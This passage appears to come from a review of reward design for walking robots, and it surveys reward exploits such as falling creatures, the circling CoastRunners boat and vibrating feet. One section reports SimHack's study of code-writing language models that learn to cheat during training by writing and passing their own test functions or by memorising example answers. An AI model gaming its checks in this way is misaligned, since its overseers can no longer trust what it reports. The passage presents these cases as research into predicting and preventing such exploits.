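Both weightings favour walking on the flat, so the designer cannot tell them apart by watching the robot there. On the slope, one makes the robot climb and the other makes it stand still, so the designer only has to decide which is right.

He and Dragan tested the tool on a simplified driving task whose reward had six terms. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than picking random situations or the most crowded roads. It proposed, for example, a fairly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash. They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. In new situations, the car broke the fewest of seven driving rules when its reward had been designed with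 the tool. In some of the situations that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car broke none of the rules because it only just avoided a collision.

The calculation in the third step takes a lot of computation. With 100 weightings and 100 situations, the program has to find the best behaviour for each of 10,000 combinations. He and Dragan could plan quickly in batches because they used simplified cars, but a legged robot would normally need a separate training run for each combination. Rudin and colleagues needed 20 minutes to train ANYmal, and at that speed 10,000 runs would take 139 days on one machine. He and Dragan leave open how to combine their method efficiently with reinforcement learning. A designer could get part of the benefit by scoring a fixed library of recorded gaits under each weighting, though the library might not contain the best gait for any of them.

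### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model the simulator's code and a description of the task. The model writes several reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each one and scores the policy on a separate measure of success. The system then gives the scores and training statistics to the model, which writes a revised batch. Eureka automates the cycle of training and revising, but it doesn't check a reward function before training with it.

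The separate measure is also a proxy. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a simulated robot can often raise its task score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. Eureka's selection by task score therefore tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

DrEureka deals with this by adding a safety instruction to the prompt. For the Unitree Go1, the task was to run at 2 metres per second. The instruction asked for steady movement with little change between actions, a torso height of 0.34 metres, a level body, and joints that stay away from their limits. The language model, GPT-4, wrote

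r = exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5g) × L × exp(−0.1d),

where v is speed, h is torso height, g is tilt and d is the change in the policy's output since the last step. L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise.

This formula passes both hand calculations. A standing robot earns at most exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, against nearly 1 for a good run. No step can earn less than zero, so falling early never increases the total. However, v is speed along a fixed direction in the simulated world, and the tilt term does not depend on which way the robot faces, so a robot running sideways or backwards in that direction would score as well as one running forwards. Ma and colleagues report natural gaits, so the omission apparently did no harm here.

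The policies were tested on a real Go1 robot on a five-metre track. Some had been trained with domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical properties between trials.

| Reward | Domain randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | Human-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Language model, no safety instruction | None | 0 | 0 |
| Language model, with safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
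| Language model, with safety instruction | Human-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| Language model, with safety instruction | Chosen by language model (average) | 1.66 | 4.64 |

Adding the safety instruction took the robot from being unable to walk to running at 1.21 metres per second. The language model's reward did about as well as the human-designed reward when both used the same human-designed randomisation, so most of the remaining gain came from better randomisation. The human-designed policy also had to handle a range of speeds, while the others trained only for 2 metres per second.

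The instruction named every quantity in the formula and even gave the torso height. The language model did useful work in turning this list into code and balancing the terms, but a person had already worked out what the reward would otherwise have left unspecified.

Later work has given language models more information about the movement. *Video2Reward* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) observes that rewards written from text alone can produce stiff gaits, such as small hops with the legs extended. Its system extracts joint paths from a video of a person or animal and gives them to the language model. After each training run, it compares the robot's movement with the video and reports the differences. This comparison could expose an odd gait that scores well on speed, but only once a policy has learned it.

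The agent in Khandelwal and Gupta's study, which was based on Anthropic's Claude, did more of the engineer's job. It read logs, changed reward weights, started training runs and stopped those that hung, while people chose the general direction. Over more than 70 runs, the agent reduced the robot's velocity error to 0.263.

The study also shows why an agent should not judge the reward functions it designs by the total reward they produce. In one late run, the agent raised the two tracking weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. The average reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the velocity error worsened to 0.282. The weights grew by 14 per cent and the reward by 13 per cent, so the larger weights can account for almost all of the increase in reward.

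In another comparison, two types of policy were trained on the same reward. One walked and earned about 66 points, while the other survived by standing still and earned about 3. The reward correctly ranked walking above standing still, so scoring the two behaviours by hand before training would not have predicted that one policy would learn to stand still.

None of these systems uses the language model to look for exploits before training. A model could easily do this, for instance by listing movements other than walking that might score well, then running the reward code on each. These studies don't measure how many faults such a review would catch.

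### Forecasting an exploit from smaller runs

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts exploits before training, though for language models that learn to write code. It forecasts the first step of a planned training run at which the model will cheat in at least half of its attempts.

For each coding problem, a forecasting program tracks the chances that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. It uses ten runs of a small model to estimate how each batch of attempts changes these chances, then simulates the planned run 100 times. Across eight set-ups for a larger model, its forecast of the typical step at which exploits took over was wrong by 11.3 per cent on average. An estimate from five real runs of each set-up was wrong by 23.5 per cent, because runs of the same set-up can give quite different results.

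The starting rate of cheating did not reliably predict how soon exploits would dominate, since some models that cheated more at first took longer to reach that point. The order of the training problems had a large effect on the timing. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose a better order, which let training continue 96.6 per cent longer before exploits took over.

The method needs a program that detects the exploit, so it cannot detect an unfamiliar one. A designer of walking robots could in principle use it for a known exploit such as vibrating the feet, but this would often save little time. When a full training run takes 20 minutes, running it and watching the robot is usually simpler.

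## Why do checks before training miss exploits?

A reward can pass every hand check and still lead to an exploit. The checks rely on a person to think of the bad movement. Most also examine the formula separately from the body, simulator and algorithm used in training.

### Exploits that look obvious afterwards

A few lines of mechanics show how much a fall could score in Sims's walking test, but nobody does that calculation unless they already suspect that falling might score well.

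People tend to overestimate how predictable an exploit was once they have seen it. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this hindsight bias and ask those who find an exploit obvious to make allowances for the experimenters. The same bias can make designers overconfident about their next review, because every exploit they remember now seems foreseeable. To test their foresight, they can list the exploits they expect before training begins and compare the list with what the search finds.

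Lehman and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for surprise: many computer programs have results that nobody can predict without running them. This rules out a general method of prediction, but it is still possible to predict some things about particular programs, such as how tall a falling pole must be to beat a slow walker. Predicting which gait a search will settle on is much harder, because it would mean following a very large number of trials, each dependent on earlier ones.

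Experts may recognise a bad result at once even though they did not think to rule it out. In a case described by Lehman and colleagues, Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to work out underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions. The results scored very well on a standard measure from geology, but an expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience would accept. Designers of walking robots are in a similar position, since they can usually recognise an unnatural gait but have no formula for a natural one.

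Listing more movements can catch more exploits, but there are too many combinations to check them all. Suppose a reviewer describes each of a quadruped's twelve joints as normal, stuck at its lower limit or stuck at its upper limit. That gives 3¹² = 531,441 postures, and judging one a minute without a break would take about a year. Checking one joint at a time needs only 24 judgements, but it misses any exploit that involves several joints at once.

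A check that compares very few behaviours may catch nothing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes rewards and revises them after training. For some robot-arm tasks, the researchers checked before training that each reward scored a skilled demonstration above random movement. This check rejected none of about 600 rewards. Sims's walking test would have passed it too, since a good walker easily outscores a creature that twitches at random.

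The same study examined the walking and crawling rewards of HumanoidBench, a published set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. The walking reward multiplies terms for upright posture, low effort and moving at up to 1 metre per second. Two of the researchers rated videos of 67 policies. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural.

To confirm that the rewards were at fault, the researchers wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place. People can therefore find exploits of these rewards without training a policy, although these researchers already suspected a fault.

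### Faults outside the formula

A reviewer with a complete list of movements could still miss exploits by scoring them in the wrong setting. Sims's falling creatures, Cheney's vibrating soft robots and Batra and colleagues' gliding humanoid all depended on something outside the reward formula.

Dharna and colleagues make this point with the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players earn extra points for hitting targets along the course. A trained boat found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned this if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had not included a lagoon.

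In StarCraft II, researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. This reward is sensible for most battles, but some enemies can regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then attack again.

A reviewer also needs to know how the program calculates the quantities in the formula. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulation in which Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake an aircraft as it landed on a ship, without putting too much force on the aircraft. Some controllers produced forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over to zero, so the most violent landings received perfect scores.

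A torque penalty can hide a milder problem of this kind. Suppose a motor's limit is 30 newton-metres and a policy requests 300. With ANYmal's weight of 10⁻⁵, the penalty for that joint is 0.9 points if the program squares the requested torque, but only 0.009 points if it first cuts the request to the limit. Both programs may have the same formula on paper, but in the second, the penalty does not discourage requests far above the limit.

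### Every repair makes a new reward

When a check or a training run reveals a fault, the designer's fix creates a new reward that nobody has reviewed yet. For example, Krčah's second measure of jumping ruled out the motionless tower but allowed the flipping pole.

Repairs to a simulator carry the same risk. Lehman and colleagues describe how William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists changed their model to forbid this, the next search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law. In the hide-and-seek game, the researchers enclosed the playing area to stop the hiders from running away forever. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders later learned to push ramps out through the walls, and the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes.

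Small repairs to rewards are routine in locomotion work. *Fast World Planner* (2026) took an existing reward for the four-legged Unitree Go2 and changed two parts of it before training for the real robot. It made the velocity terms mixtures of a wide and a narrow curve so that the robot would follow commands more precisely. For commands below 0.1, it switched off the penalties on how the feet swing and encouraged a normal standing pose.

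In the earlier calculation of Bora's creeping robot, a single bell curve of width s = 0.5 led to a drift of about 0.05 metres per second. Averaging that curve with one of width 0.1 reduces the drift to about 0.004 metres per second, and the wide curve still guides a robot that is far from its commanded speed.

Under the standing rule, a command of 0.09 now comes with a reward for standing and a command of 0.11 does not. The designers may want exactly that, but a reviewer would still have to score slow walking and standing again for commands on both sides of the boundary.

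Repeating the whole review after each change takes time, and a reward with 19 terms has 171 pairs of terms that might affect each other. A designer can easily automate part of the work by saving a recording of every bad gait found so far and running each new version of the formula on all of them. This shows whether an old exploit earns extra reward again, as slipping slightly did for Kim and colleagues' imagined engineer, but it does not reveal new exploits.

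### Rewards tuned to one training set-up

Designers often judge a repair by whether the next training run goes well. The reward may then suit the algorithm and settings they use, and work badly with others. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry.

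The designer chooses four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real goal over all of training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They used only 107 rewards to compare the algorithms PPO, DDQN and A2C. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the ranking stayed the same, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

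| Change in training | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Discount from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO to DDQN | −0.04 |

A reward that worked well in one set-up was little more likely than any other to work well in another. The scores cover all of training, so they partly measure how quickly an agent learned. Two rewards with the same best policy could therefore rank far apart.

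Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, to design a reward for this task. Each had an hour, chose an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents before submitting a final design. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 16 participants (53 per cent) had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task.

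One participant gave −0.05 points for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. A rough calculation shows why this reward fails in some layouts. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking earns at least 0.44 points a step. The alternative is to go to the food, eat until thirsty and return.

| Steps between food and water | Chance of reaching the food before becoming thirsty | Points per step for going back and forth | Points per step for staying at the water |
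|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | Over 0.6 | At least 0.44 |
| 9 | 39% | About 0.4 | At least 0.44 |

When food and water are nine steps apart, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat. A test with food and water close together would not reveal this fault. The program chose a new layout at random for each training run, and a third of placements put food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained only three agents therefore had about a 30 per cent chance of never seeing such a layout.

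Booth and colleagues trace many of these faults to how participants thought about rewards. Of the 30 participants, 83 per cent ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards to match, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. A designer of walking robots makes the same mistake by rewarding an upright torso because being upright is good, without considering how much reward a robot could collect by standing still.

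The study also found that participants overfitted their rewards to their own set-up. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is broad, because it includes rewards that did much worse with only one algorithm, even one the participant never intended to use. But some differences were very large. With DDQN, one participant's final reward scored 1,031, while an earlier attempt scored 138,092.

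The numbers may not apply to walking. Hungry Thirsty has an exact measure of success, which walking lacks. Its rewards also have only four settings, while a walking reward may have 19. More settings give a designer more ways to fit a reward to one set-up, but nobody has used this method to measure the effect on legged robots. The choice of algorithm can matter for them. In Yi and colleagues' work, Spot trotted under one algorithm and tended to pronk under another.

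Booth and colleagues suggest writing two versions of the reward. One states the task and stays fixed, and the other is a training aid that the designer can change along with the algorithm. A reviewer of a walking reward would then know which numbers the designer chose to define the task and which ones to make PPO learn faster.

### Whether a known exploit takes over

A reviewer who has found a loophole still cannot tell from the reward alone whether training will exploit it. The most detailed measurements come from language models learning to write code. Deng and colleagues, who built the SimHack forecasting program, recorded 325 training runs across 33 set-ups, all with deliberate loopholes. In most runs, the model could get full marks by writing its own test function and passing it. In the other 20, it could get full marks by memorising the answers to the examples in the question.

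Cheating took over at very different points in different set-ups, even when the loophole and the starting model, and so the initial rate of cheating, were the same. It tended to take over sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, which gave training more chances to reinforce an exploit. If one attempt in 1,000 is an exploit, 16 attempts at a problem include at least one about 1.6 per cent of the time, and 64 attempts about 6.2 per cent. Cheating also took over sooner when training started with the easy problems, possibly because correct answers became rare later on and offered less competition.

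How common a behaviour is early in training can also be a poor guide to how common it will become. Early in the runs with visible examples, most of the answers that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions and few were clearly memorised, but the memorised ones came to dominate.

SimHack's average error of 11.3 per cent in forecasting when cheating would take over may slightly overstate its accuracy. One of the eight set-ups, which had a low learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, probably because cheating never took over before training ended. The other seven averaged 12.9 per cent. The ten small runs behind the forecasts took about 133 hours of graphics-processor time and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves computing time from the third set-up onwards. It needs those small runs, on the same collection of problems, and a detector for the exploit.

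These results do not show how often or how soon exploits take over in locomotion. An equivalent study would use a walking reward with a known loophole, such as the short reward that led the A1 to vibrate its feet. A detector could count how many times each foot strikes the ground per second. The researchers would vary the network size, learning rate, number of simulated robots and order of terrains, and repeat each set-up with several random seeds. For each run, they would record the first policy update, if any, at which half of the trials showed vibration. At 20 minutes a run, 325 runs would take four and a half days on one machine.

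### The case for a short training run

Since training in simulation is so quick, a designer could reply that the best way to look for exploits is to train a policy and watch it. A trial run does not require anyone to imagine the exploit first, and it tests the formula together with the actual body, starting position and simulator. It also shows what the search is likely to reach, which the worst-case test W(c) cannot do. After a repair, the designer can run it again.

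A trial training run often takes little computing time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, training a humanoid policy took about 35 minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Trial runs can also reveal differences between rewards that a code check misses. In one example from the study, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed a check that the code ran properly, but the policies trained on them succeeded between 0 and 89 per cent of the time.

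This reply is largely right for a simulated walking robot that resets instantly after a fall, provided that someone watches the result. Video shows some faults much better than others. The two researchers gave the humanoid's movements the lowest possible score for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings, but they were much less able to judge speed by eye. Force can be even harder to see. In a simulated care task, a robot arm scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

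A walking robot's torques and foot impacts are hard to see, so the designer should record them during the trial run even if the reward leaves them out. Having a model watch the videos is not yet a reliable substitute. In one study, on robot tasks where policies scored highly, the automated judge was typically wrong by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice the error of the human raters.

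A single clean run is also weak evidence. If an exploit takes over in one run out of five, it will be absent from all three of a designer's runs about half of the time. The designer would need 14 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which takes under five hours at 20 minutes a run. The runs should cover different commands and terrains as well as different random seeds. Participants in Booth and colleagues' study could train as many agents as they could in an hour, and more than half still submitted a faulty reward.

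### When a short run is not enough

Some exploits appear only after training has gone well for a while. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play *Pokémon Red* and earned a reward whenever the screen showed something new. The reward worked as intended at first, and the agent quickly left the starting room. Outside, it stopped exploring and stayed near animated water and flowers, which kept producing new images. A trial that ended when the agent left the room would have missed this exploit.

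Stopping early also gives rare exploits less time to turn up. ANYmal's training of 147 million steps equals about 147,000 full-length trials. An exploit that arises by chance in one trial out of 100,000 has a 77 per cent chance of occurring during the full run but only a 14 per cent chance during the first tenth. The test run should therefore be as long as the planned one. It should also use the same size of network, because several of the faults Pan and colleagues reported did harm only with larger networks.

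At that point the trial is the full training run, with an inspection before anyone relies on the policy. This is acceptable for a 20-minute simulation but less useful when a run takes days or the designer needs to compare thousands of set-ups. Smaller runs can then reveal some faults with less compute, but they may miss an exploit that only the larger run can reach.

Training on a real robot removes most of the advantages of simulation. ANYmal's 20 minutes of training contained 34 days of simulated walking, so even a tenth of that experience would take one real robot more than three days without a pause. With an untrained policy, the robot would keep falling for much of that time, and someone would have to stand it up and repair the damage.

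A simulated trial also cannot reveal exploits that depend on something missing from the simulator. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell evolved an electronic circuit on real hardware to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. One circuit got a near-perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the circuit alone would have contained no radio waves to pick up. If a walking robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator, its reward depends on real sensors, which can be wrong in ways the simulator does not reproduce. Cully and colleagues' camera, for example, was sometimes wrong when their robot flipped over.
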